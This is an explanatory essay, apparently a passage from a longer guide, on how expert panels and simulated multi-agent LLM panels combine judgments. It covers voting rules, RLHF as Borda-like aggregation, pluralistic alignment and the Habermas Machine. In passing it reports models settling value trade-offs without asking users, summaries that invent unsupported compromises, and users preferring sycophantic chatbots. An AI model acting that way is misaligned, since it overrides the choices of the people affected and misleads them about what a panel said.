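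Labels can add to the confusion. *Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Utilization and Appropriateness across the United States* describes criteria for restoring blood flow through narrowed heart arteries. In those criteria, "uncertain" meant that doctors needed more research or more information about the patient. In 2013 the label became "may be appropriate". Neither label fits the ten lens ratings, because more research might not resolve the panel's split if the two halves value life without glasses differently.

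### What each rule keeps and discards

| Rule | Result for the ten ratings | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | The size of every rating | Whether the ratings form one cluster or two |
| Median | 5 | The middle of the order | How extreme the ratings on either side are |
| Majority vote | 5–5 tie | The number of members on each side | How far each member leans |
| 75% agreement threshold | No consensus | Whether one side is large enough | How close it came |
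| Weighted mean (the five high raters count double) | 6.1 | More of the favored members' views | Equal influence |
| Mean without the highest and lowest rating | 5 | The less extreme views | The most extreme ones |

One unusual rating can shift the mean enough to change a panel's result. If eight of nine members rate a treatment 7 and the ninth rates it 1, the median is 7 but the mean is 6.3. On the RAND scale, 7 is "appropriate" and 6.3 is "uncertain". Murphy and colleagues generally prefer the median for this reason, but only if the ratings don't form two clusters. In a split panel, the median is less stable than the mean. If five of ten members rate a treatment 2 and the other five rate it 8, the mean and median are both 5. If one member then changes a 2 to an 8, the mean rises to 5.6 and the median to 8.

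Murphy and colleagues also advise panels to report the spread, usually as the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the ratings. For the ten lens ratings it runs from 2 to 8. But the ratings 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 9 have the same interquartile range, mean and median, even though they are spread across the scale instead of split into two camps. Only a count of how many members chose each number shows the difference.

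For quantities with a true value, averaging usually beats voting. Huber and Delbecq compared the mean of judges' estimates with a vote among ten equal intervals, using the midpoint of the winning interval as the result. With five fairly accurate judges, the expected error was 1.8% of the scale for the mean and 3.1% for the vote. With twenty judges, the errors were 0.9% and 2.7%. The vote can't improve much further because even when the judges always pick the right interval, its midpoint is off by about 2.5% of the scale on average. The mean does better because the judges' random errors cancel out, but averaging doesn't remove errors they share.

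On questions of value, an extreme rating may come from a member with a lot at stake, which is a reason to use the mean, since it reflects how extreme each rating is. But a member who honestly favors a 7 can rate a treatment 9 to raise the mean. If the median is below 7, this exaggeration doesn't change the median.

Holding a vote can also change what people decide. In jury experiments reviewed by Murphy and colleagues, voting led to more deadlocks than deliberation alone, and to larger damages awards. Juries that voted early deadlocked less often than those that voted late, and in open ballots the order of voting could affect the outcome. Timing also matters for model agents. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a majority among agents may not last, because they keep revising their answers as they read each other's reasoning. A designer therefore has to decide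 in advance which round's answers count.

### How the definition of agreement changes the result

Naylor and colleagues asked 16 people how long patients in 438 scenarios could safely wait for a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The scale ran from 1 (emergency) to 7 (long delay), with 8 and 9 for patients who should not have the procedure. The researchers then applied several definitions of agreement to the same ratings. The comparison uses the broad categories "treat" (1–4), "wait" (5–7) and "do not treat" (8–9).

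| Members who had to agree | On the same number | On the same broad category |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 0% of scenarios | 11% |
| At least 75% | 1.4% | about 59% |
| A simple majority | 23.2% | – |

The panel agreed on almost nothing or on more than half of the scenarios, depending on whether a report counts exact numbers or broad categories. Broad categories make chance agreement more likely, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because kappa, which corrects for chance, was still higher for categories (0.43) than for exact numbers (0.16). For patients with severe unstable angina, 88% of the ratings were between 1 and 4. The members largely agreed that these patients needed treatment soon but not on exactly how soon, and whether that counts as agreement depends on what a doctor needs to know.

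Leaving out unusual ratings also has a large effect. In Scott and Black's study of gallbladder removal, all eight surgeons gave ratings in the same third of the scale for 35% of scenarios. Dropping the two ratings furthest from the median raised this to 57%. Also counting ratings within any three neighboring points, such as 6 to 8, as agreement raised it to 61%, but this looser definition made no difference when all eight ratings were kept. Dropping the two ratings also reduced clear disagreement, with at least one rating in the 1–3 range and one in the 7–9 range, from 26% of scenarios to 8%.

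Six specialists on a panel of eight might rate an operation 8 while the only family doctor and the only patient rate it 2. Dropping the two outliers would discard a quarter of the ratings and make the rest unanimous. An outlier may be a careless mistake or the panel's only informed objection, and its distance from the median doesn't show which.

RAND's test for a split panel keeps every member's rating, but the number of ratings needed at each end of the scale rises from three to four when a panel has 11 to 13 members. Suppose seven members rate a treatment 8 and three rate it 2, so the result is "uncertain". If an eleventh member joins and also chooses 8, the three low ratings no longer count as disagreement and the treatment becomes "appropriate".

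### Why strict thresholds produce bland statements

Suppose each of ten members has an independent 90% chance of accepting a statement. The chance that at least eight accept it is 93%, but the chance that all ten do is 35%. Each member would need about a 99% chance of accepting the statement for the chance of unanimous support to reach 90%.

Statements that nearly everyone accepts tend to rule out very little. One panel member may want surgeons to offer multifocal lenses to anyone with healthy eyes, another only to people who don't drive at night, and a third to nobody. All three could accept "surgeons should discuss the choice of lens with the patient", which gives a surgeon little help with that discussion. Murphy and colleagues warn that very strict definitions of agreement yield either "anodyne" statements or none at all.

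Relaxing the threshold for agreement brings other problems. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes a citizen task force on a disputed public housing plan. In its first year, the group worked by consensus, which took a long time and left some members unhappy with the outcome. In its second year, it required a two-thirds majority. Members felt they had more influence, but some stayed away from votes for strategic reasons, and the process failed.

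### A threshold that also limits opposition

The GRADE grid is a voting form for panels that can't settle a recommendation by discussion. *Use of GRADE grid to reach decisions on clinical practice guidelines* (Jaeschke, Guyatt and colleagues, 2008) describes how an international sepsis panel used it. Members voted privately for one of five options, ranging from a strong recommendation for a treatment to a strong recommendation against it. To recommend for or against a treatment, the panel needed at least 50% of members in favor and fewer than 20% preferring the alternative. A strong recommendation also needed at least 70% of members to endorse it as strong.

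| Treatment | Strong for | Weak for | No recommendation | Weak against | Strong against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids, when blood pressure responds poorly to initial treatment | 5 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steroids, when blood pressure responds well | 0 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Preventive antibiotics for patients on ventilators | 0 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Activated protein C, for patients at high risk of death | 6 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

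Almost all panel members favored activated protein C, but only 27% wanted a strong recommendation, so the panel made a weak one. On preventive antibiotics, nine members were in favor, nine against and four neutral, so the panel made no recommendation. The vote on steroids for patients who respond well is less clear, because 57% opposed them but 24% were in favor, and a strict reading of the rule would block any recommendation. Jaeschke and colleagues say only that the two steroid votes showed a clear preference for weak recommendations over strong ones.

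Because the grid's rule limits opposition, it treats neutral votes differently from votes against. A proposal with 55% in favor and 45% neutral passes, but one with 55% in favor and 45% against fails. A plain 75% threshold would reject both but accept a proposal with 75% in favor and 25% against, which the grid's rule rejects. If the ten lens ratings were votes, the five supporters would meet the 50% requirement, but the five opponents would block the recommendation.

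Jaeschke and colleagues report that the votes quickly ended long arguments. Most of these researchers had helped write the guideline, so they are not neutral judges. A vote that ends an argument may also still give the wrong answer.

### Giving some members more weight

Weighting makes sense if some members are right more often and the organizers know who they are. Flores and White combined business students' stock market forecasts in four ways. Weighting the students by past accuracy gave the smallest errors. Equal weights and weights based on the students' confidence gave the largest, but all the differences were small. Murphy and colleagues advise against weighting without data on members' performance in similar tasks, and guideline panels rarely have such data.

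Confidence can be a poor basis for weighting models too. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) ran a very small model 128 times on each of 12,032 exam questions and treated each set of eight answers as one voter. Voters were right 35.4% of the time overall, but the quarter with the highest raw self-ratings were right only 32.1% of the time. Choosing voters by the average of eight self-ratings worked better (51%), and choosing them by how closely their eight answers agreed worked best (59%). The model's settings made its answers unusually random, so larger models may rate themselves more accurately.

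When the question is about values, there is no past accuracy to base the weights on. Counting the patient's vote twice is a decision about whose interests matter more, and a designer has to defend it on those grounds.

### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

Majority voting can fail to produce a clear winner when there are three or more options. Suppose three members rank three lenses, one as A > B > C, another as B > C > A and the last as C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the chair holds a vote between two lenses and then another between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so the chair can decide the result by choosing the order of the votes.

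The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for every possible set of rankings, place X above Y whenever all members do, and compare X with Y using only the members' preferences between those two. It must also have no dictator, meaning a member whose strict preferences always become the group's.

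Designers can test which rule is right most often on questions with known answers, so Tillmann's inference that there is no optimal way to combine model agents' answers is too strong for those questions. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that use the size of ratings, such as the mean, although these rules require one member's 8 to mean about the same as another's. Majority preferences also can't form a cycle if the options lie along a single scale and each member prefers options closer to their favorite. "Offer", "consider" and "do not offer" usually meet these conditions, but three different lenses may not.

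### The discursive dilemma

A group can contradict itself even when it votes only on yes-or-no questions. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires payment if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Does the defendant owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
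| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant therefore pays damages if the court votes on the premises and applies the law to the results, but not if it votes directly on damages. Philosophers and legal scholars call this the discursive dilemma or the doctrinal paradox.

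A guideline panel could face the same problem if it recommends a lens only when the benefits outweigh the harms and the evidence is certain enough. High voting thresholds don't prevent this. Suppose a recommendation depends on five conditions, and each member of a ten-person panel rejects one of them, with two members rejecting each condition. Every condition would have 80% support and pass a 75% threshold, so the panel would issue a recommendation that none of its members supports.

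Neither way of voting is always more accurate. Suppose each of three members judges each of two premises correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When both premises are true, voting on the premises leads to the right conclusion 61% of the time, while voting on the conclusion does so only 49% of the time. When just one premise is true, voting on the premises wrongly supports the conclusion 17% of the time, compared with 11% for voting on the conclusion. A panel that votes on premises would therefore approve more good treatments but also more bad ones.

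Voting separately on the premises also helps guideline panels by showing whether members disagree about facts or values. A panel can vote directly on the recommendation as well and report any conflict between the results, so that readers know the recommendation depends on the voting procedure.

### Training on pooled preferences is also an aggregation rule

Before anyone sets up a simulated panel, the model's developers have usually already merged many people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. A program then gives each response a score *u* that predicts these choices, and the developers train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The standard formula for the probability that people prefer response *a* to response *b* is

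e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*))

Preference learning gives each response a single score, even when people disagree about it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that these scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs of responses.

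Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A > B > C and the other 40% rank them B > C > A. The table gives the share of people who prefer each response to each of the others.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most people put A first. B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. But B wins only because C is included; with only A and B to compare, A would have won by 60% to 40%. The developers' choice of which responses to compare can therefore decide the winner, even when the extra response is nobody's favorite.

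Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. In this example, the 60% who favor A could falsely rank C above B. A's average would stay at 60%, while B's would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose the information inconveniences each of 80 users by one unit and benefits each of 20 users by ten units. The net gain is 120 units, but 80% of users vote against including the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

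One partial remedy is to fit a range of possible scores to each response, so that a wide range signals disagreement. This was tested on data that combined judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the standard method scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. Using a score near the bottom of the range cut this to 13% and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness (66% against 68%). Using the average score from the same range raised it to 32%. The improvement therefore came from penalizing responses that people might strongly object to, which is itself a different rule for combining judgments.

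### Voting and consensus among model agents

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven rules for groups of three agents with different personas. Under the three consensus rules, each agent stated whether it agreed with the previous answer, and the discussion ended when more than half, more than 66% or all of them agreed, depending on the rule. Under the four voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted by choosing one answer, ranking the answers, dividing points among the answers, or approving as many as they liked.

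Kaesberg and colleagues recommend voting for reasoning tasks, where it did 13.2% better on average, and consensus for knowledge tasks, where it did 2.8% better. The results for individual tasks support this advice less strongly. The voting averages here exclude approval voting, and the single agent reasoned step by step.

| Task | Small model: voting | Small model: consensus | Large model: voting | Large model: consensus | Large model: single agent |
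|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| Harder professional knowledge | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| Multistep reasoning | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| Murder mysteries | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |

The largest gap, on murder mysteries, arose because the small model often failed to follow its instructions under the consensus rules. It disappeared with the large model. The gap on reading comprehension remained, but consensus did better on questions that the text didn't answer. The large model working alone beat the average of both kinds of rule on four of the six tasks. The groups also talked for 3.4 rounds on average before a vote but only 1.4 before consensus, so the results don't isolate the effect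 of the rule.

Approval voting usually failed. On the general knowledge test, 59% of the small model's discussions ended in a tie because the agents approved nearly every answer. The program then used the first agent's answer, so many group decisions depended on which agent came first.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *L-MAD* that whether consensus or ranked voting worked better depended on the model. Their agents judged whether provisions of Japanese law supported a given statement. Consensus did better with two models of about 30 billion parameters (88.5% against 84.8%, and 88.6% against 85.2%), while voting did better with two models of 8 billion parameters (89.4% against 87.2%, and 68.5% against 64.5%). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that weaker agents accept each other's errors too easily when they have to agree. The pattern is plausible, but four models and 264 questions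 are too few to treat it as a firm rule.

A simple vote among three independent answers, with no discussion, beat both methods on the strongest model (90.0%) and the weakest (73.1%). This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that debate adds little to a vote. Designers should therefore try a vote on the first answers before adopting a more elaborate rule.

### Delegation

Sakai and colleagues tested a rule that lets uncertain voters pass on part of their vote. Each voter gives eight answers, and a voter whose answers mostly agree keeps most of its vote for its own choice. It divides the rest among voters whose reasoning resembles its own. They pass on part of what they receive in the same way, until every vote has reached an answer.

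This method was right on 42.2% of the questions, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote. On one philosophy question, it overturned a 10–6 majority for the wrong answer. The ten voters had used unrelated arguments, while the six had reasoned alike, so much of the weight the ten passed on went to the six.

Sakai and colleagues derived a formula for when this happens. Suppose *k* voters form the majority and *m* the minority, with *n* voters in all. Let α be the share of the vote that a voter on one side keeps, and λ the share of the remainder that crosses to the other side. The minority wins if

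*n* [λ₁(1 − α₁)/α₁ − λ₂(1 − α₂)/α₂] > *k* − *m*

where 1 marks the majority and 2 the minority. In the philosophy example, the majority kept 28.7% of its votes and sent 53.4% of the rest across, while the minority kept 32.7% and sent 48.1% across. The left side is about 5.4, which is more than the majority's lead of 4.

The formula doesn't account for which answer is correct. On an engineering question with a 7–7 tie, the voters with the wrong answer were more consistent, so their answer won. The overall gain may also be smaller than it looks, because Sakai and colleagues counted a tied majority vote as wrong. Delegation can break ties, so some of the improvement may come just from giving an answer.

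### When nobody chooses the rule

A designer can also ask a model to weigh everyone's views without naming a rule. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested this approach. In one case, one person rated five options 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and another rated them 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. A rule that maximizes the total picks the third option, which has a total of 10 but leaves the first person with a 1. A "least misery" rule, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, picks the fourth, which has a total of 8 and gives both people a 4.

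When the two rules conflicted and the prompt named neither, the models chose an option 93% to 98% of the time without asking which rule to use. On randomly generated ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the highest total in 95.5% of its answers, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 59.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 43.9%. On real film ratings, the figures were 55.6%, 60.9% and 26.9%, in the same order. Repeating the same prompt changed the choice in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model.

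When Du told the models which rule to apply, they answered correctly in all 1,500 trials, so the arithmetic was not the problem. When the prompt told them not to decide the trade-off themselves, they almost always explained the alternatives and asked for a decision. A designer can therefore prevent this artifact by naming the rule or by having the model leave the choice to the people affected.

### Which rule for which question

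| Question | Suitable rule | What to publish with the result |
|---|---|---|
| How much more common are halos? | Mean or median of private estimates | The spread of estimates |
| Did a trial assign patients at random? | Majority of the first private answers | The vote count, and a check of the trial report if the vote was close |
| Is a lens appropriate for one kind of patient? | Median, with a rule for detecting a split | The number of members who chose each rating |
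| Does a lens meet several conditions for a recommendation? | Votes on each condition and on the conclusion | Any conflict between them |
| Which of three lenses is best? | Votes on each pair, or a Borda count | The result for every pair |
| How many extra halos are worth accepting? | A threshold that also limits opposition | The objections and who holds them |

For questions of fact, researchers can test rules on questions with known answers and revise these choices accordingly. For questions of value, choosing a rule means taking a position on fairness. Maximizing the total lets many people's small gains outweigh one person's large loss. The least-misery rule protects that person but can deny everyone else a substantial benefit.

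A panel should choose its rule before anyone sees the judgments, since otherwise the organizers can pick the rule that gives the answer they want. They can still apply other rules to the saved judgments afterwards with little extra work. If the median, a majority vote and the GRADE grid's rule all give "consider", the choice of rule hardly matters. If only one of them does, readers need to know which one and why the panel chose it.

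## Writing one answer from several viewpoints

A panel can vote that surgeons should "consider" multifocal lenses, but someone still has to write down which patients should have them and why some members objected. Many simulated panels have no ratings to count. Each agent writes a paragraph, and a model merges the paragraphs into one answer, often with no rule in its prompt for choosing what to keep.

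### Three aims for a pluralistic answer

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic, meaning that it reflects the variety of people's values and perspectives.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population agree with it. A steerable model answers faithfully from whichever view the user or designer selects. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

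In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) compare the three aims using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets, and note that each aim needs different evidence. The same comparison works for a patient who asks, "Should I choose a multifocal lens?"

| Aim | Invented answer | Evidence that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | "Many people choose one to avoid reading glasses. Others choose a standard lens because halos bother them at night. Some decide on price." | Real patients hold these views, and no reasonable view is missing |
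| Steerable (view: a night driver) | "Choose a standard lens, because halos would trouble you most when you drive." | Night driving really does govern the answer |
| Distributional | "Yes" in 60% of runs, "no" in 40% | In a survey, 60% of patients say yes |

A distributional answer is poor advice because a patient who asks once gets a yes or a no by chance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest distributional answers for tasks such as trying out a survey, where researchers want to know the spread of answers. This approach also requires someone to choose the population, and it repeats a common opinion often, even a harmful one. Steering can produce stereotypes when the selected group is too broad. An Overton answer can create false balance by giving a weakly supported view the same space as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support each view has, although they note that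 models struggle with this.

A model can also match a population's overall preferences while misrepresenting the groups within it. In an example adapted from Wu and Bodhwani, suppose half of all patients drive at night, and 20% of night drivers would choose a multifocal lens, compared with 80% of other patients. Overall, 50% would choose one. A model that swaps the two groups' answers also gets 50%.

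### Summarize, select or average

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, built an early system that pursues all three aims. They trained six copies of a small model on different collections of text, drawn from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. When a user asks a question, each of these "community models" writes a comment. A separate main model then uses the comments in one of three ways:

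- For an Overton answer, it reads all six comments and summarizes them in one response.
- For a steerable answer, it selects the comment that best reflects the requested view and bases its response on that comment.
- For a distributional answer, it reads one comment at a time and gives a probability for each possible answer. A program then averages the six sets of probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population.

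The weights in the third method can decide the result. Suppose the three communities are keen readers, people content with glasses, and night drivers. After reading each community's comments, the main model has a probability of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively, of answering "yes" to the lens. If the communities make up 50%, 30% and 20% of patients and are weighted by size, the average is 0.51, a narrow yes. With equal weights, the average is 0.40, and the answer becomes no.

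Feng and colleagues report that summarizing the comments raised the coverage of relevant values by 68.5% on average. Simply telling a model to reflect diverse values often produced a stock "on one hand, on the other" response. But using a program that judges whether one text follows from another, Feng and colleagues found that only 51.2% of the comments were reflected in the final answer, and 33.8% of the answer's sentences matched none of the comments. They consider some of this new material useful, because the main model may supply views that the communities missed. On a guideline panel it would be a problem, because readers would attribute to the panel something that no member had said.

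A newer approach is to train one small model to cover several views by itself, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes. This removes a step where views can get lost, but it also removes the separate comments, so nobody can compare the answer with them.

### Personas written for each medical case

Left-leaning and right-leaning news models are an odd choice for medical dilemmas. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with personas that a model writes for each case. In its system, EthosAgents, DeepSeek-R1 first reads the scenario and creates six personas, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stakeholder role. One example is a "Public Health Steward" who values collective wellbeing, reasons as a utilitarian and has a duty to reduce harm across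 the population. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, then writes a comment from each persona's point of view. The main model summarizes, selects or averages these comments, as in Modular Pluralism.

Zhong and colleagues tested the system on VITAL, a collection of health dilemmas and survey questions. For the Overton aim, VITAL lists the values relevant to each of 1,649 situations, and a program checks what percentage of those values the answer reflects.

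| Main model | No added perspectives | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 25.1 | 42.7 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

EthosAgents covered the most values with five of the seven models, but Gemma-7B and ChatGPT covered more without a panel. Modular Pluralism covered fewer values than the unaided model in six of seven cases. Adding perspectives can therefore narrow an answer, perhaps because the main model focuses on the comments and leaves out what it would otherwise have mentioned. Even the best system missed more than half of the listed values.

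One of the larger gains is also uncertain. Zhong and colleagues report a score of 42.7% for Qwen2.5-14B, but their separate comparison of models for writing the comments lists 25.5% for what appears to be the same setup. If the lower figure is right, EthosAgents did worse than the unaided model there too.

Most of the benefit came from the first few personas. With Qwen2.5-7B, coverage was 38.0% with one persona, 40.4% with two, 43.7% with three and 44.3% with six. Detailed personas also helped. When Zhong and colleagues reduced each persona to its name, core value and right or duty, coverage with six personas fell to 36.4%, below the 38.0% for one full persona.

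EthosAgents also had the highest steering accuracy with six of the seven models (58% to 67%) and came closest to the human distribution of answers with all seven. These models are small or old, so the gains may not be the same size with current ones. Mentioning a value also raises an answer's coverage score, whether or not the answer helps anybody decide. Human raters also judged EthosAgents more pluralistic than the unaided model, but the raters were two of the paper's co-authors.

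### The Habermas Machine

Modular Pluralism and EthosAgents merge comments that models wrote. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, merges the opinions of real people. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works as follows:

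1. The members of a small group, usually five people, each spend five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, judging by what that person wrote.
4. A program combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule and passes on the leading candidates. The rule prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.
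5. The people rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately criticizes the winner. The system drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account, and the people rank those.
7. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a competing statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words against 105), though participants still endorsed them more strongly after adjustment for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

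The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time, and in a separate test they ranked statements written with the critiques above new ones written without them. Groups were also less divided after using the machine, as the gap between the shares for and against a position grew by about eight percentage points. The gap did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions.

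Tessler and colleagues measured the minority's influence by placing every opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. Minorities averaged 29% of a group and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. But people's own opinions moved toward the majority more often than away from it, so giving a minority space in the text did not stop it from shrinking.

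Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4, which chooses between drafts, contributed most to the high endorsement. A designer who asks a model for a single summary omits the election.

### Objections to the machine

Most of the published criticism concerns the machine's purpose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several critics. Volpe argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system that searches for the most acceptable statement is based on a misreading of the theory it is named after. Palomo Hernández notes that the training data, the target and the voting rule all reflect choices about what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that such tools turn political conflict into a technical problem. Communications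 of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but calls for AI to support the human relationships in deliberation, whereas participants in these experiments never spoke to each other.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this in the original paper. They wrote that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement that remains. This is a good answer if the statement describes the disagreement. But the system selects the statements it predicts people will approve of, and people might also approve of one that leaves out the awkward part of the disagreement.

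The 2026 paper describes further weaknesses. In large groups, seeking endorsement might produce short, bland statements, much as strict voting thresholds do. The ranking model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and their votes would then count for less without anyone noticing. The machine doesn't check facts, so a group with a false belief may get a well-written false statement. For a thousand people, the paper suggests merging opinions at 100 tables of ten, then merging the tables' statements in groups of ten, then merging those results. Readers could inspect each level, but a view held by one person at every table could disappear in the first merge.

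When a group votes, it can rank only the statements that someone has drafted, out of an almost endless number of possible ones. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a remedy based on a "proportional veto", which lets any part of the group block a share of the possible statements in line with its size.

Tessler and colleagues reproduced their main results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. No independent team seems to have published a replication.

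These results don't show that the method would work for a simulated panel. Real people wrote the opinions, corrected the statements and voted, so a bad prediction in step 3 could not settle the outcome alone. If agents play all these parts, "endorsement" means that a model approved of a model's text. Shao found that agents reached full agreement far more often than the people they stood in for, so their approval would be weak evidence. *Habermolt* (2026) falls between the two cases, because its AI agents represent actual users. This saves people from continually reading and writing as the discussion develops, but the result depends on how accurately each agent represents its user.

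### Five ways to spoil a summary

Suppose a simulated panel of ten discusses multifocal lenses. Seven members would offer them to people with healthy eyes who rarely drive at night. Two would not offer them at all because they think reading glasses are a small inconvenience. The last member would offer them only to patients who have first seen a picture of halos. A model could merge these views into any of the following sentences.

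| Merged sentence | Artifact | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The choice of lens should reflect individual circumstances." | Vagueness | Everyone can accept it, and it rules nothing out |
| "Opinion is divided on whether to offer multifocal lenses." | False balance | Seven against two sounds like an even split |
| "Most members support offering multifocal lenses." | Lost conditions | Healthy eyes and night driving have disappeared |
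| "Offer the lenses to people with healthy eyes who rarely drive at night." | Lost minority view | The two objections and the request for a picture are missing |
| "Offer a multifocal lens in one eye and a standard lens in the other." | Unsupported compromise | No member proposed it, and the panel saw no evidence about it |

The fourth sentence is the hardest to catch, because it is clear and accurately states what most members think. The fifth is the most dangerous, because it proposes a different treatment with its own risks while sounding like a fair compromise. Members might still notice such mistakes in a summary that a model passes between rounds, but they have no later round in which to correct the final text.

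A faithful version can be as short as "Seven of ten members would offer multifocal lenses to people with healthy eyes who rarely drive at night. Two would not, because they consider reading glasses a small inconvenience. One would first show patients what halos look like."

The designer can check a draft against the members' comments in both directions, as Feng and colleagues did. Checking that every sentence follows from at least one member's comment would catch the lens in one eye. Checking that every comment appears in the draft or on a list of points left out would catch the missing picture of halos. Neither check catches false balance, so the designer also needs to count the members behind each view.

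A model is not yet a reliable judge for this work. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, tested whether models could count the distinct opinions in a passage, match arguments to opinions and tell which side a mixture of arguments favored. The models tended to find too many opinions, for example when two sentences expressed the same view in different words. They also misread concessions. A sentence such as "halos are a nuisance, but I'd still choose the lens" supports the lens, yet a model may file it under objections. Minority views need an extra check by a person, given how models underrepresented them in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*

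### One recommendation or several views

A patient can't have an average of two lenses, so at some point someone has to decide. A patient who asks for advice may be frightened, tired or willing to trust someone who has read the trials. A list of six perspectives leaves the decision to the person least prepared to make it. It can also protect the adviser, who can't be wrong if they recommend nothing. Even Wu and Bodhwani, who write about pluralism, accept that a single merged preference is useful when a system has to choose an action.

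The opposite case is that a single confident answer discourages people from thinking about what they want. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbots with one voice lead users to rely on them too much, narrow users' opinions and make different people's ideas more alike. It proposes showing several personas side by side. On this view, the effort of comparing them is a benefit because users have to weigh the trade-offs themselves.

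There is little evidence on which of these effects is larger. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mostly tested pluralistic systems with automatic scores or expert ratings and seldom with ordinary users. They also cite research in which people preferred chatbots that agreed with them too readily, so user satisfaction would be a misleading test.

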